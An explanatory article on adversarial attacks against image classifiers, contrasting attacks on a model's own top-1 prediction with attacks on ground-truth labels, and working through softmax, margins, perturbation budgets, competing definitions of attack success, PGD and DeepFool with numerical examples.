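# Attacks on a Model's Own Top-1 Prediction and How They Differ from Attacks on Ground-Truth Labels

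## What is a model's top-1 prediction, and what does it mean to attack it?

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs, such as photographs, into a fixed list of classes. An adversarial attack searches for a small change to an input that makes the classifier put it in a different class. Usually a person sees the same thing in both versions. The US standards institute, NIST (2025), lists demonstrations against linear spam filters in 2004 and credits Szegedy and colleagues with showing about a decade later that deep neural networks for images are easy to manipulate in the same way.

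A model's top-1 prediction is the class it ranks first for a given input. To attack that prediction, an attacker runs the model on an unmodified photograph, notes the top-1 class, and looks for a small change to the photograph that lowers the model's confidence in that class until another class overtakes it. The attacker can do this without knowing what the photograph shows. Most accounts of adversarial attacks start instead from the correct label, so if the photograph shows a cat, the attacker wants any output but "cat".

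### Scores, probabilities and the top-1 class

Suppose a model classifies photographs as cat, fox or dog. For each photograph, its last layer produces one number per class, called a logit. A logit can be positive or negative and means little on its own. For one photograph, the logits are 2.0 for cat, 1.5 for fox and 0.0 for dog.

The softmax function turns logits into probabilities. It raises the constant e to the power of each logit and divides each result by the total:

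p(class) = exp(logit of that class) / sum of exp(logit) over all classes

Here the three exponentials are 7.39, 4.48 and 1.00, which add up to 12.87, so the probabilities are about 0.574, 0.348 and 0.078. The top-1 class is the one with the highest score, in this case cat. Softmax never changes the order of the classes, so the class with the largest logit also has the largest probability.

Top-1 accuracy is stricter than measures such as top-5 accuracy, which counts an answer as right if the correct class is among the five the model scores highest. The two can differ widely. *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, 2016) reports 78.4% top-1 and 94.0% top-5 accuracy for a conventionally trained network on unaltered photographs from ImageNet, a large public image collection. An attack on the top-1 prediction succeeds even if the class the model originally predicted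 only drops to second place.

Now suppose that an attacker alters the photograph slightly and runs the model again.

| Class | Clean logit | Clean probability | Altered logit | Altered probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 2.0 | 0.574 | 1.4 | 0.381 |
| Fox | 1.5 | 0.348 | 1.7 | 0.515 |
| Dog | 0.0 | 0.078 | 0.1 | 0.104 |

The original photograph is the clean input, and the model's top-1 class for it, cat, is the clean class. The attacker fixes the clean class before the search begins. The model ranks fox first on the altered input, so its prediction has flipped.

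### Confidence and margin

Confidence means the softmax probability of a class, which for cat falls from 0.574 to 0.381. It is less trustworthy than the term implies because it depends heavily on the scale of the logits a network happens to produce. Doubling all three logits would raise the confidence in cat from 0.574 to 0.721 without changing the ranking. Adding 10 to each would have no effect, since softmax depends only on the differences between logits.

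Confidence varies a good deal between models. *Exploring Misclassifications of Robust Neural Networks to Enhance Adversarial Attacks* (Schwinn, Raab and colleagues, 2021) compared 19 networks that other researchers had trained to resist attack, all on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. Two of the networks had an average confidence of 0.948, and fifteen averaged 0.666. The other two never reached 0.51 on any prediction, so a confidence of 0.574 would be unremarkable in most of these networks but above the maximum for those two.

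The margin is often more convenient for tracking an attack. It is the clean class's logit minus the highest logit among the other classes. In the example, it starts at 2.0 − 1.5 = 0.5 and ends at 1.4 − 1.7 = −0.3. A margin of zero is a tie, and the prediction flips when the margin falls below zero. Raising e to the margin gives the ratio of the clean class's probability to that of the most probable other class. Since exp(0.5) is about 1.65, the model initially assigns cat about 1.65 times the probability of fox.

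Confidence in the clean class can fall a long way without changing the top-1 prediction. With three classes, a class can rank first with any confidence above one third. If the altered logits had been 1.6, 1.5 and 0.9, confidence in cat would have dropped to about 0.416, but cat's logit would still have been the highest by 0.1. Most of the confidence cat lost would have gone to dog, which started too far behind to overtake it.

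### The perturbation budget

If the attacker could change the photograph without limit, the task would be trivial, because they could replace it with a picture of a fox. Attacks therefore have a perturbation budget, the largest change allowed, usually written ε (epsilon).

To the model a photograph is a long list of numbers, one for each colour channel of each pixel. The perturbation is the list of differences between the altered numbers and the clean ones. Researchers mostly measure its size in one of two ways:

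- The L-infinity size is the largest single difference. A budget in this measure is a limit on each number separately, or, as *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent* (2025) puts it, each pixel's value must stay within ε of the original.
- The L2 size is the square root of the sum of the squared differences, that is, ordinary straight-line distance. A budget in this measure limits the total, and the attacker chooses where to spend it.

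A colour photograph of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 numbers, here scaled to run from 0 to 1. An L-infinity budget of 8/255, or about 0.031, lets an attacker shift every number by that amount, which adds faint noise with an L2 size of about 1.74. An attacker with an L2 budget of 1.74 could add the same noise, but could also turn one black pixel white and leave the rest of the picture unchanged, which the L-infinity budget does not allow.

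To interpret a budget, readers need to know how the change is measured and on what scale. Kurakin and colleagues state ε in pixel values from 0 to 255, so their ε of 8 equals about 0.031 on a scale from 0 to 1. Some attacks, such as the one by Szegedy and colleagues, have no fixed budget and look for the smallest change that works.

The budget is also a proxy for whether the picture still shows the same thing, which is harder to measure. Schwinn and colleagues describe the norm bound as a common way to enforce similarity in meaning. But it is an imperfect proxy, since an already ambiguous picture may need very little change to show something else.

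### What the attacker aims for and what the attacker can see

In an untargeted attack, the attacker tries to move the prediction from one class to any other. In a targeted attack, the attacker tries to move it to one particular class. In the example, the altered photograph succeeds as an untargeted attack on cat and as a targeted attack towards fox, but fails as a targeted attack towards dog.

Definitions of untargeted and targeted attacks usually mention the true label, but the distinction does not depend on it. *Probabilistic Adversarial Training* (2026) defines an untargeted attack as one that makes the classifier's output differ from the image's true label, and a targeted attack as one that forces a chosen label other than the true one. The survey *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses* (2020) instead describes an untargeted attack as preventing the model from assigning a specific label to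 an input, which the attacker can attempt by minimising the model's score for that class. The class could come from a human annotator or from the model's own prediction on the clean input, and the minimisation would be the same. A targeted attack does not need a human label either. One of the targets Kurakin and colleagues use is the class the model rates least likely, which would be dog for the photograph above.

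Attackers also differ in how much they know about the model. NIST separates white-box attacks, in which the attacker has full knowledge of the system, from black-box attacks, in which the attacker has little or no knowledge and can at most send inputs and read the outputs. In gray-box attacks, the attacker has partial knowledge, such as the network's design but not its trained parameters. White-box access matters mainly because it lets the attacker compute gradients, which measure how the output would respond to a tiny change in each number of the input.

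Black-box attacks divide further by what the model returns for each query. In a score-based attack, the attacker sees confidences or logits, and can tell that the search is working when the confidence for cat falls from 0.574 to 0.55 to 0.50. In a decision-based attack (some papers say "hard-label"), the attacker sees only the top-1 class, so there is no sign of progress until the answer changes from cat to fox. Even so, NIST reports that recent techniques typically need fewer than 1,000 queries.

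An attacker who has all of a model's parameters may still not know what a given photograph shows. But even an attacker who sees only the model's top-1 class can learn the class it predicts for the clean image with a single query. Papers do not always take advantage of this. *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* (2026) considers attackers who see only the top-1 class, but still defines success by the ground-truth label.

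### Three things that people call "the label"

Much of the confusion in this area comes from the word "label", which can refer to any of the following:

- the clean class, which the model produces;
- the ground-truth label, which somebody, usually a human annotator, recorded for the input in a dataset, and which scoring treats as correct;
- the true class, which is what the input really is.

The clean class is available for any input the model accepts, but a ground-truth label exists only where somebody has recorded one. Schwinn and colleagues use one symbol for the ground-truth label and another for the class with the largest logit. The clean class and the label often differ. The network of Kurakin and colleagues has 78.4% top-1 accuracy, so its clean class disagrees with the recorded label on roughly 10,800 of the 50,000 ImageNet validation images.

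The recorded label is harder to distinguish from the true class, and writers draw the line differently. *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) posits a ground-truth classifier and interprets it as how a human would classify the data. Goodfellow (2018), in *Defense Against the Dark Arts*, disagrees with that kind of reading. He argues that human labellers may be the best approximation available in tasks such as recognising objects, but that "human perception is not the definition of truth", and that adversarial examples should count as errors against an absolute standard of correct behaviour. His position allows that a recorded label can be wrong, for example because an annotator misjudged a blurred photograph or clicked on the wrong box.

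Many papers use one word for the clean class, the recorded label and the true class, often because they assume a case in which all three coincide. Kurakin and colleagues introduce the problem with a clean input that the model already classifies correctly, and *Stop Walking in Circles!* treats an adversarial example as meaningful only under that condition. If the model and the annotator are both right about the clean input, all three are the same class, such as "cat", and using one word for them causes no confusion.

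The example does not rely on that assumption. The logits, the probabilities, the margin and the flip from cat to fox are the same whether the animal in the photograph is a cat, a fox or a dog, and whether its dataset label is correct, wrong or missing.

### An unsettled name

A "prediction-stability attack" tries to move the model's top-1 prediction away from the clean class without using a ground-truth label. The name is descriptive, not an established term. In NIST's terminology, this is an evasion attack, which alters inputs to a trained model, but that category also includes attacks on the ground-truth label.

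Most papers that use the model's own prediction call their attacks untargeted. Kurakin and colleagues recommend replacing the true label with the model's most likely predicted label, and treat this as a variant of existing methods that needs no new name. *GAP++* (2020), which trains one network to generate perturbations against another, describes the traditional untargeted objective with a formula that compares the model's output on the altered image with its output on the clean one and uses no human label. Readers therefore have to check the formula to find out which label an "untargeted" attack uses.

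Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and Robustness*, use the more exact term "prediction change" when an attack on a model is judged by comparing its predictions on the original and perturbed inputs, without reference to the ground truth. *The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning* (2018) attributes this definition of success to Szegedy and colleagues and much of the work that followed. The term does not specify how the attacker searches. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) uses similar wording but adds a condition, counting an attack on a realistic model as successful when the predicted class changes while the original label is preserved.

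The shorter name "stability attack" already has another meaning. *Can Adversarial Training Be Manipulated By Non-Robust Features?* (Tao, Feng and colleagues, 2022) uses it for slight changes made to the training data before adversarial training, a defence in which developers train a model on attacked inputs with the correct labels. The attacker makes these changes so that the model still fails on altered inputs after this training. A prediction-stability attack changes neither the training data nor the model.

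## What should the prediction on the altered input be compared with?

Whether an attack has worked depends on what the model's prediction on the altered input is compared with. Diochnos and colleagues point out three options: the model's prediction on the clean input, the true class of the clean input, and the true class of the altered input. Papers have used all three, often under the same name, "adversarial example".

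Write x for the clean input and x' for the altered one. The model is h, so h(x) is the clean class and h(x') is the top-1 class after the alteration. The truth is c, so c(x) is the true class of x. The three definitions of a successful attack are:

- prediction change: h(x') ≠ h(x);
- corrupted instance: h(x') ≠ c(x);
- error region: h(x') ≠ c(x').

A prediction-stability attack aims for prediction change, where the model predicts a different class for the altered input than for x. In the corrupted-instance view, the model receives a damaged copy of x and should still recover the class of the original. In a third view, the attacker tries to push x into the error region, the set of all inputs on which the model is wrong.

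The learning-theory paper *On the Hardness of Robust Classification* (Gourdeau, Kanade and colleagues, 2019) calls the error-region version "exact in the ball" and the corrupted-instance version "constant in the ball", where the ball is the set of all inputs within the budget. Gourdeau and colleagues interpret the first as concerning how faithful the model is to the truth, and the second as concerning how sensitive its output is to corruption of the input. *When are Local Queries Useful for Robust Learning?* (2022) says the two contradict each other in some respects.

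### From a single input to a risk

Each definition gives a risk, which is the probability that an input drawn at random from the data has at least one successful alteration within the budget ε:

Prediction-change risk = Pr[ some x' within ε of x has h(x') ≠ h(x) ]

Corrupted-instance risk = Pr[ some x' within ε of x has h(x') ≠ c(x) ]

Error-region risk = Pr[ some x' within ε of x has h(x') ≠ c(x') ]

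With a budget of zero, the only candidate for x' is x itself. The prediction-change risk is then 0 for every model, however inaccurate, while the other two risks equal the model's ordinary error rate.

These formulas concern whether a successful alteration exists, regardless of whether an attacker could find it. An attack can fail to find one that exists, so the rates researchers measure by running it on a test set can understate the risk.

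The definitions also differ in the information they require. Prediction change requires only running the model on both inputs. Corrupted instance also requires the true class of the clean input, and in practice, the recorded label is used for this. Error region requires the true class of every altered input the attacker might try, which datasets almost never contain.

### When the three definitions agree

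If the model is right about the clean input, then h(x) = c(x). The prediction on the altered input therefore differs from h(x) exactly when it differs from c(x), so prediction change and corrupted instance coincide.

If the alteration doesn't change the true class, so that c(x') = c(x), the corrupted-instance and error-region definitions coincide, whether or not the model classified the original input correctly.

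If both conditions hold, all three definitions pick out the same altered inputs. Diochnos and colleagues call the first condition "initial correctness" and the second "truth proximity".

Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* that both conditions usually hold in practice, because classifiers are accurate and perturbations are small, and that the three definitions therefore tend to be nearly equivalent. Recent papers still use different definitions. *Random Logit Scaling* (2026), for example, states the prediction-change condition but describes the result as an incorrect prediction. *SDM* (2026) uses the corrupted-instance definition, comparing the prediction on the altered input with the ground-truth label of the original.

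The following cases, using the cat and fox classes from before, show what happens when one of the conditions fails.

| Case | True class, clean → altered | Prediction, clean → altered | Prediction change | Corrupted instance | Error region |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both conditions hold | cat → cat | cat → fox | success | success | success |
| Model wrong, then right | fox → fox | cat → fox | success | failure | failure |
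| Model wrong both times | fox → fox | cat → cat | failure | success | success |
| Truth changes, prediction follows | cat → fox | cat → fox | success | success | failure |
| Truth changes, prediction stays | cat → fox | cat → cat | failure | failure | success |

Initial correctness fails when, for example, the model classifies a photograph of a fox as a cat. If the attacker changes the prediction to fox, they have corrected the model, which is a success only under the prediction-change criterion. If the prediction stays cat, the attack fails under that criterion, although the model is wrong about both versions. *Get Global Guarantees* (2025) raises the related question of whether a misclassified original should count as the adversarial example relative to a close neighbour that is classified correctly. The paper leaves the question open and keeps the usual definition.

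Truth proximity fails when the alteration changes the input's true class, which happens more easily in some datasets than in others. The thesis *Sample Complexity of Robust Learning against Evasion Attacks* (2023) contrasts CIFAR-10, where boats and dogs are far apart, with MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. It shows digits that a few strokes would turn into an eight, and one that a reader could take for a one or a seven. *Revisiting Adversarial Risk* (Suggala, Prasad and colleagues, 2018) reproduces images in which changing 4.5% of the pixels changes the true class. If the model's prediction changes along with the true class, the model was right both times, but this still counts as a successful attack under both the prediction-change and corrupted-instance definitions. If the true class changes and the prediction doesn't, only the error-region definition treats the result as an error.

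### The perfect classifier

If a model is right about every possible input, h and c are the same function and the model's error region is empty. No alteration can make it wrong, so its error-region risk is zero at every budget.

The same model can score very poorly under the other two definitions. If two inputs with different true classes are within the perturbation budget of each other, a perfect model must classify them differently, and both definitions count that as a successful attack.

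Gourdeau and colleagues give an extreme example. Each input is a row of bits, and its true class depends on whether the number of ones among certain chosen bits is odd or even. Flipping any one of the chosen bits changes the true class, so with a budget of one flip, the perfect model has a corrupted-instance risk and a prediction-change risk of 1. A model that always answers "odd" has a prediction-change risk of 0 because its prediction never changes. If all rows are equally likely, its corrupted-instance risk is only 1/2, because it is right about half the inputs and stays right when they are altered.

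That last figure illustrates a general weakness of measuring prediction change. A network that always makes the same incorrect prediction would pass, which *Statistically Robust Neural Network Classification* (Wang, Webb and Rainforth, 2019) gives as a reason not to judge a whole network by changes in its predictions.

The perfect classifier also matters to a wider dispute about whether a model can be both accurate and robust. Some published results suggest that it cannot, but Suggala and colleagues argue that the conflict arises only from how robustness is usually defined. If two points lie close together and have different true classes, any accurate classifier must change its answer somewhere between them, and the usual definitions count that change as a failure.

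They prove that the conflict disappears if only alterations that preserve the true class count as adversarial. Any classifier that minimises the sum of ordinary error and adversarial risk, with any weight on the risk, is then also as accurate as any classifier can be. The proof assumes that the standard of truth is the most accurate classifier possible. It also allows any function as a model, so it does not show that training will find such a classifier. They get the same result without restricting the alterations if almost no input has a neighbour within the budget with a different true class, which is truth proximity again.

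### A case where the numbers can be worked out

Diochnos and colleagues compared the definitions on a problem simple enough to solve exactly. Each input is a string of n bits, and all strings are equally likely. A monotone conjunction outputs 1 if every bit in a chosen set is 1, and 0 otherwise. The truth c and the model h are both monotone conjunctions, and |c| and |h| are the numbers of bits in their sets. The attacker flips bits, and robustness is the smallest number of flips needed for the attack to succeed, averaged over all inputs.

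For prediction change, there are two kinds of input to consider. If all of the model's bits are 1, which has probability 2^(−|h|), the model answers 1 and the attacker needs one flip to change that. Otherwise the model answers 0, and the attacker must flip every one of its bits that is 0. On average half the bits are 0, so the total is

prediction-change robustness = |h|/2 + 2^(−|h|)

This formula does not include the ground truth, so two models of the same length get the same score even if one is perfect and the other uses entirely the wrong bits.

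For the error region, robustness is infinite if h = c and at most 1 + min(|h|, |c|) if the two rules differ. The attacker can turn on every bit in the shorter rule, which makes it output 1. If the other rule also outputs 1, the attacker turns off one bit that appears only in that rule. The rules then disagree, so the model is wrong after at most 1 + min(|h|, |c|) flips.

Suppose a model predicts 1 only when ten bits are all 1, but the true label is 1 whenever the first two are 1. On uniformly random inputs, its prediction-change robustness, the average number of flips needed to change its prediction, is 5 + 1/1,024, or about 5.001. Its error-region robustness, the average number of flips needed to reach an input it misclassifies, is about 1.004. The attacker turns on whichever of the two relevant bits are off, which takes one flip on average, and needs another only when the eight irrelevant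 bits are all 1, which has a probability of 1 in 256.

Now compare a perfect model, which looks at exactly the two relevant bits.

| Definition | Ten-bit model: average flips | Ten-bit model: risk with one flip | Perfect model: average flips | Perfect model: risk with one flip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction change | 5.001 | 1.1% | 1.25 | 75% |
| Corrupted instance | 4.001 | 25.2% | 1.25 | 75% |
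| Error region | 1.004 | 74.8% | infinite | 0% |

Measured by prediction change, the flawed model is four times as robust as the perfect one. Under the error-region definition, the perfect model is more robust. An attacker who can flip one bit can change the ten-bit model's answer on only 11 of the 1,024 settings of its bits, but on 766 of them the model is either already wrong or can be made wrong with one flip.

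The ten-bit model is wrong about a quarter of clean inputs before any attack, so it could be dismissed as a bad model. Experiments by Diochnos and colleagues answer this objection using a standard learning algorithm, FIND-S, on rows of 100 bits. The algorithm starts with a rule that looks at all 100 bits, and whenever a training example's true class is 1, it drops every bit that is 0 in that example. If the true class depends on 20 bits or more, such examples turn up less than once in a million draws. The algorithm had 7,232 examples, so it almost never dropped any bits.

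The resulting rule and the true rule both output 0 on almost every input. For true rules of 14 to 99 bits, the average error was below 0.0001. Yet prediction-change robustness was about 50 flips, while error-region robustness was about half the number of bits in the true rule, or around 10 flips for a true rule of 20 bits.

High accuracy on clean inputs is therefore not enough to make the definitions agree. In this experiment, initial correctness holds for nearly every input, but truth proximity fails because about ten flips change the true class from 0 to 1 while the model still predicts 0. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues' claim that the definitions are nearly equivalent depends on the perturbations being small enough to preserve the true class, as well as on the model being accurate.

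The size of the gap also depends on the learning algorithm. Diochnos and colleagues tried a second algorithm, which under their settings learns rules of at most eight bits. The three measures were much closer together, and almost equal when the true rule had 20 bits or more, because the learned rule was now shorter than the true one. The exceptions were true rules of up to eight bits, which the algorithm learned perfectly, making error-region robustness infinite.

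### The case for the error region, and the trouble with measuring it

Diochnos and colleagues recommend the error-region definition as the default, mainly because only that definition guarantees that the altered input is misclassified. A corrupted-instance success guarantees this only if we also assume that the true class has not changed. For a prediction change, we must normally assume both that the true class has not changed and that the model classified the original input correctly.

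The choice of comparison affects what a theorem proves. Diochnos and colleagues show that when inputs are n random bits and n is large, an attacker who can flip about 1.17 times the square root of n bits can raise any model's error rate from 1% to 50%. For 10,000 bits, that is about 117 flips. They contrast this with an earlier result by Fawzi and colleagues for Gaussian inputs, which shows that small perturbations can change the prediction but not that the new prediction is wrong. Neither result covers photographs, whose pixels are not independent random bits.

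In practice, the true label c(x') is rarely available. Wang and colleagues describe the error-region definition as "typically not measurable", because nobody has labels for the perturbed points, and use the corrupted-instance definition for their own measure of risk. Gourdeau and colleagues favour the error-region definition but accept this difficulty. To apply it, a learner needs some way to ask for the true class of inputs outside its data.

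More labelled clean data does not necessarily help, as another of their examples shows. Suppose the first two bits are equal in every clean input, and the true class is given by either the first bit or the second. Both rules give the same labels on clean data, so no amount of it can show which rule is true. The rules disagree when one of the two bits is flipped, so any model's prediction on the altered input is wrong under one of them. Under at least one of the rules, the model's error-region risk with a single flip is therefore 1/2 or more.

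For photographs, researchers handle the missing labels by keeping the budget small and assuming that the true class has not changed. Under that assumption the error-region and corrupted-instance risks are equal, so Wang and colleagues and Diochnos and colleagues could run the same calculation and get the same number. Diochnos and colleagues allow that the other definitions could serve as approximations when c(x') is unknown, but they want to keep the definition separate from the method of estimating it. The remaining dispute is over how to interpret the number when the assumption fails, as it sometimes will on a task such as reading ambiguous digits.

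If a prediction-stability attack changes the model's prediction on an unlabelled photograph, counting that change as an error assumes that the model was right about the clean photograph. Without labels, there is no direct way to check this.

The error region also depends on whether c stands for human judgement or some absolute standard. If c is defined as whatever people say, people's error-region risk is zero by definition. *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (2018) rejects that kind of definition because it would make adversarial examples for humans impossible. Prediction change avoids this problem because an experimenter can compare a person's answers before and after the alteration without deciding which of them is true.

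### A stricter definition

Suggala and colleagues combine the two conditions. They use a reference classifier, such as human vision, to define the true class, and count an alteration as adversarial only if the model agrees with the reference on the clean input, the reference gives both inputs the same class, and the model disagrees with the reference on the altered input. Of the five cat and fox cases above, only the one that meets both conditions qualifies.

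Diochnos and colleagues summarise the definition of Suggala and colleagues as requiring both the corrupted-instance and error-region conditions, which is slightly looser than the original. If an alteration turns a cat into a fox and the model answers "dog", the prediction differs from both true classes and so meets the summary, but it does not meet the original definition because the true class has changed.

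Definitions that require the true class to stay the same can still differ on inputs that the model already misclassifies. Suggala and colleagues exclude these inputs as ordinary classification errors. *Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality* (2025) also requires an unchanged true class, but under its definition a perturbation of zero is adversarial if the model misclassifies the clean input. A photograph of a fox that the model calls a cat is therefore excluded by the first definition but already adversarial under the second. A prediction-stability attack treats the photograph like any other input and succeeds only if it changes the prediction from cat to another class.

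## How does an attack lower confidence in the clean class?

Step by step, a prediction-stability attack works as follows:

1. Run the model on the clean input x and store its top-1 class, c.
2. Propose an altered input x' within the perturbation budget.
3. Run the model on x' and compute an objective, a number that measures how well c is doing.
4. Use the result to choose the next proposal. Stop when the top-1 class is no longer c, or when the allowed number of steps runs out.

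The stored class has to stay fixed. If the attack instead lowers confidence in whichever class leads at each step, the result is the same while cat leads. But once fox overtakes cat, the attack starts lowering confidence in fox, which tends to put cat back in front. An attack that stops at the first flip avoids this problem, but one that runs for a set number of steps and returns its last input may end up back at cat.

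Random starting points can cause a similar mistake. If random noise changes the prediction from cat to fox before the attacker stores the class, the attack will move the prediction away from fox. It may then report success on an image for which the model again predicts cat.

Papers do not always specify that the predicted class comes from the clean input. *FDA* (Ganeshan, B.S. and Babu, 2019) uses the name "most-likely" for attacks that make the substitution Kurakin and colleagues recommend, but defines the predicted class only as the one with the highest predicted probability.

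### Three objectives

The attacker can measure the model's confidence in the clean class in several ways. The table uses the running example, where the logits for cat, fox and dog change from (2.0, 1.5, 0.0) to (1.4, 1.7, 0.1).

| Objective | Formula | Clean | Altered | The attacker tries to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | p(c) | 0.574 | 0.381 | lower it |
| Cross-entropy loss | −log p(c) | 0.555 | 0.964 | raise it |
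| Margin | logit of c − highest other logit | 0.5 | −0.3 | lower it |

Probability and cross-entropy always rank two altered images the same way for the attacker, because taking a logarithm preserves order. An attack that only compares candidates and keeps the best therefore makes the same choices with either measure, apart from rounding.

An attacker who minimises the margin, which is the clean class's logit minus the highest other logit, can choose a different image from one who minimises the clean class's probability or logit. Suppose the clean class is cat, and two candidate images have logits (1.6, 1.5, 0.9) and (1.7, 1.8, −0.3) for cat, fox and a third class. The first image has both the lower cat logit and the lower cat probability (0.416 against 0.446), so an attacker minimising either one would choose it, even though the model still predicts cat. An attacker minimising the margin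 would choose the second image, which the model classifies as fox, because its margin is −0.1 and the first image's is 0.1.

### The gradient of the cross-entropy loss

An attacker with white-box access can compute which way to change the image instead of guessing. Write z for the logits. Since p(c) is exp(z_c) divided by the sum of all the exponentials, the cross-entropy loss is

L = −log p(c) = −z_c + log( sum over j of exp(z_j) )

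The derivative of the second term with respect to any logit z_j is exp(z_j) divided by the sum, which is the softmax probability p_j. The first term contributes −1 for the clean class and nothing for the others. So the derivative is p_c − 1 for the clean class and p_j for every other class, or in one line:

gradient of L in the logits = p − e_c

Here e_c is the one-hot vector of the clean class, with a 1 in that class's position and 0 everywhere else. In the example this is

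(0.574, 0.348, 0.078) − (1, 0, 0) = (−0.426, 0.348, 0.078)

The loss rises fastest if cat's logit falls and the other two rise, with fox's rising about four and a half times as fast as dog's. The three numbers add up to zero because adding the same amount to every logit does not change the probabilities.

The attacker can change the logits only by changing pixels, so the attack needs the gradient with respect to the image. *Perturbation Analysis of Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks* (2020) gives this gradient as a sum of the logits' gradients with respect to the image, each weighted by the corresponding number above. Fox gets more weight than dog because the model already gives fox a higher probability.

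The gradient of the probability objective is −p(c) times the cross-entropy gradient, or (0.244, −0.200, −0.045), which lies along the same line but is smaller. The gradient of the margin objective is (1, −1, 0), so dog has no effect unless its score exceeds fox's.

The formula also shows why recomputing the class works against the attack. After the prediction flips from cat to fox, the probabilities are (0.381, 0.515, 0.104). If the attacker keeps cat as the class, the cross-entropy gradient is (−0.619, 0.515, 0.104), which pushes cat further down. If the attacker switches to fox, the gradient is (0.381, −0.485, 0.104), which raises cat and lowers fox.

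### Projected gradient ascent

The standard way to use this gradient is projected gradient descent, or PGD, which *Fast and Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with Minimum-Margin Attack* (2022) credits to Madry and colleagues. Despite the name, the attacker climbs, because the aim is to increase the loss. *Scale-Invariant Adversarial Attack for Evaluating and Enhancing Adversarial Defenses* (2022) writes out the version for an L-infinity budget ε. With the clean class c in the loss, it is:

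x'_0 = x + random noise between −ε and +ε

x'_(t+1) = Clip( x'_t + η · sign( gradient of L at x'_t ) )

The sign function replaces each number in the gradient with +1, −1 or 0, so every pixel value with a nonzero gradient moves by the same step size η in the direction that raises the loss. Clip then moves any value more than ε from its original back to that limit. Implementations also keep each value within the valid image range, such as 0 to 1.

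If an attack with a budget of 8/255 and a step size of 2/255 starts at a clean pixel value of 0.500, and the gradient keeps the same sign, the value reaches its limit of about 0.531 after four steps. A fifth step would take it to 0.539, and Clip brings it back to 0.531. All 3,072 values of a small colour photograph move in this way at once, and the attacker recomputes the gradient after each step because the network's response changes as the image does.

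Replacing c in L with the ground-truth label gives the label-based version of the attack. Taking a single step of size ε from the clean image gives the fast gradient sign method, an older attack.

### Why very confident models are harder to climb

The cross-entropy gradient is p − e_c, so it shrinks towards zero as confidence in the clean class approaches 1. Multiplying the example's logits by 10 gives (20, 15, 0). The ranking is the same, but confidence in cat rises to about 0.993 and the gradient shrinks to about (−0.0067, 0.0067, 0.0000).

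How much a small gradient matters depends on how the attack uses it. With the sign function, a pixel moves by η whether its gradient is 0.1 or 0.00001, so a small gradient does not weaken the attack until the computer rounds it to zero. If the logits are 300 times their original size, fox's probability is about e^(−150), which is too small for ordinary 32-bit arithmetic to represent. The computed gradient and its sign are then exactly zero, so the attack does not change the image. *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (2020) describes this failure, in which a model looks robust only because the computed gradient is zero.

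Without the sign function, PGD runs into trouble much earlier. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) re-examined a published defence against which PGD with cross-entropy succeeded only 8.5% of the time at a budget of 0.1, while PGD with the margin succeeded over 32% of the time. The implementation had left out the sign, so the length of each step depended on the size of the gradient. The cross-entropy gradient was often 0.00001 or less where the model was confident, and could reach 1 where its top two classes were nearly tied. The margin's gradient typically varied by no more than a factor of ten. Most of the margin's apparent advantage in that experiment therefore came from leaving out the sign function.

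Still, the margin does remove the cause of the problem. *Towards Million-Scale Adversarial Robustness Evaluation With Stronger Individual Attacks* (2024) points out that the margin loss is the sum of an untargeted and a targeted cross-entropy loss. If t is the strongest other class, lowering c while raising t means increasing

−log p(c) + log p(t) = z_t − z_c

The log of the sum of exponentials appears in both terms of the margin and cancels. This removes the part of the formula that flattens out at high confidence, so the margin's gradient with respect to the logits is (1, −1, 0) at any level of confidence.

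The margin still grows with the scale of the logits, and Schwinn and colleagues cite severe failures on models with exceptionally large logits. *Reliable evaluation* therefore divides the margin by the gap between the highest and third-highest logits. In the example, this ratio is 0.5/2.0 = 0.25, and it stays 0.25 if every logit is 300 times larger. The ratio performed best on average in the paper's large comparison, though it could do poorly on classifiers whose output jumps abruptly.

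A more basic weakness of the margin loss is that it targets whichever rival class currently scores highest, even if that rival can't overtake the clean class. *An Alternative Surrogate Loss for PGD-based Adversarial Testing* (2019) gives an example with three classes and an image reduced to one number. Increasing the number brings one rival closer to the clean class but never past it within the budget, while decreasing it lets the other rival overtake. PGD with the margin loss moves in a direction that depends on its random start, so it succeeds half the time, and 75% of the time with two independent starts. In a more extreme version, two starts succeed only 25% of the time. The paper's solution is to run a separate attack towards each rival.

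### DeepFool and the smallest change that works

PGD takes a budget and looks for the most damage within it. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *DeepFool*, turn the problem round and look for the smallest change r, measured by L2 size, that alters the model's "estimated label":

minimise the size of r, subject to h(x + r) ≠ h(x)

The estimated label is the model's own top-1 class, so DeepFool is a prediction-stability attack.

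For a linear classifier with two classes, there is an exact solution. Such a classifier computes f(x) = w·x + b and picks one class if the result is positive and the other if it is negative. The boundary is where f equals zero, and the shortest route to it runs straight along w. Setting r = s·w and solving f(x) + s·‖w‖² = 0 for s gives

r = −f(x) · w / ‖w‖², with length |f(x)| / ‖w‖

Suppose w = (3, 4), so ‖w‖ = 5, and f(x) = 1. Then the perturbation is r = (−0.12, −0.16), which has length 0.2. It changes f by 3 × (−0.12) + 4 × (−0.16) = −1, which brings f exactly to zero. The classes are tied there, so Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues multiply the final perturbation by 1.02 to cross the decision boundary.

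A neural network is not linear, but DeepFool treats it as linear near the current image. It computes the step for that approximation, takes it, and repeats from the new position until the prediction changes. With more than two classes, it estimates the distance to each rival k by dividing the difference in logits by the size of the difference in their gradients:

distance to k ≈ |z_k − z_c| / ‖gradient of z_k − gradient of z_c‖

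It then steps towards the nearest one. The class c in this formula is always the one from the clean image.

The class with the nearest decision boundary may not be the runner-up. In the running example, cat leads fox by 0.5 and dog by 2.0. If the gradient difference has size 1 for fox and 10 for dog, dividing each gap by that size gives estimated distances of 0.5 and 0.2, so DeepFool moves the input toward dog. Choosing the class with the smallest gap would select fox instead, because that rule ignores how quickly each gap can close.

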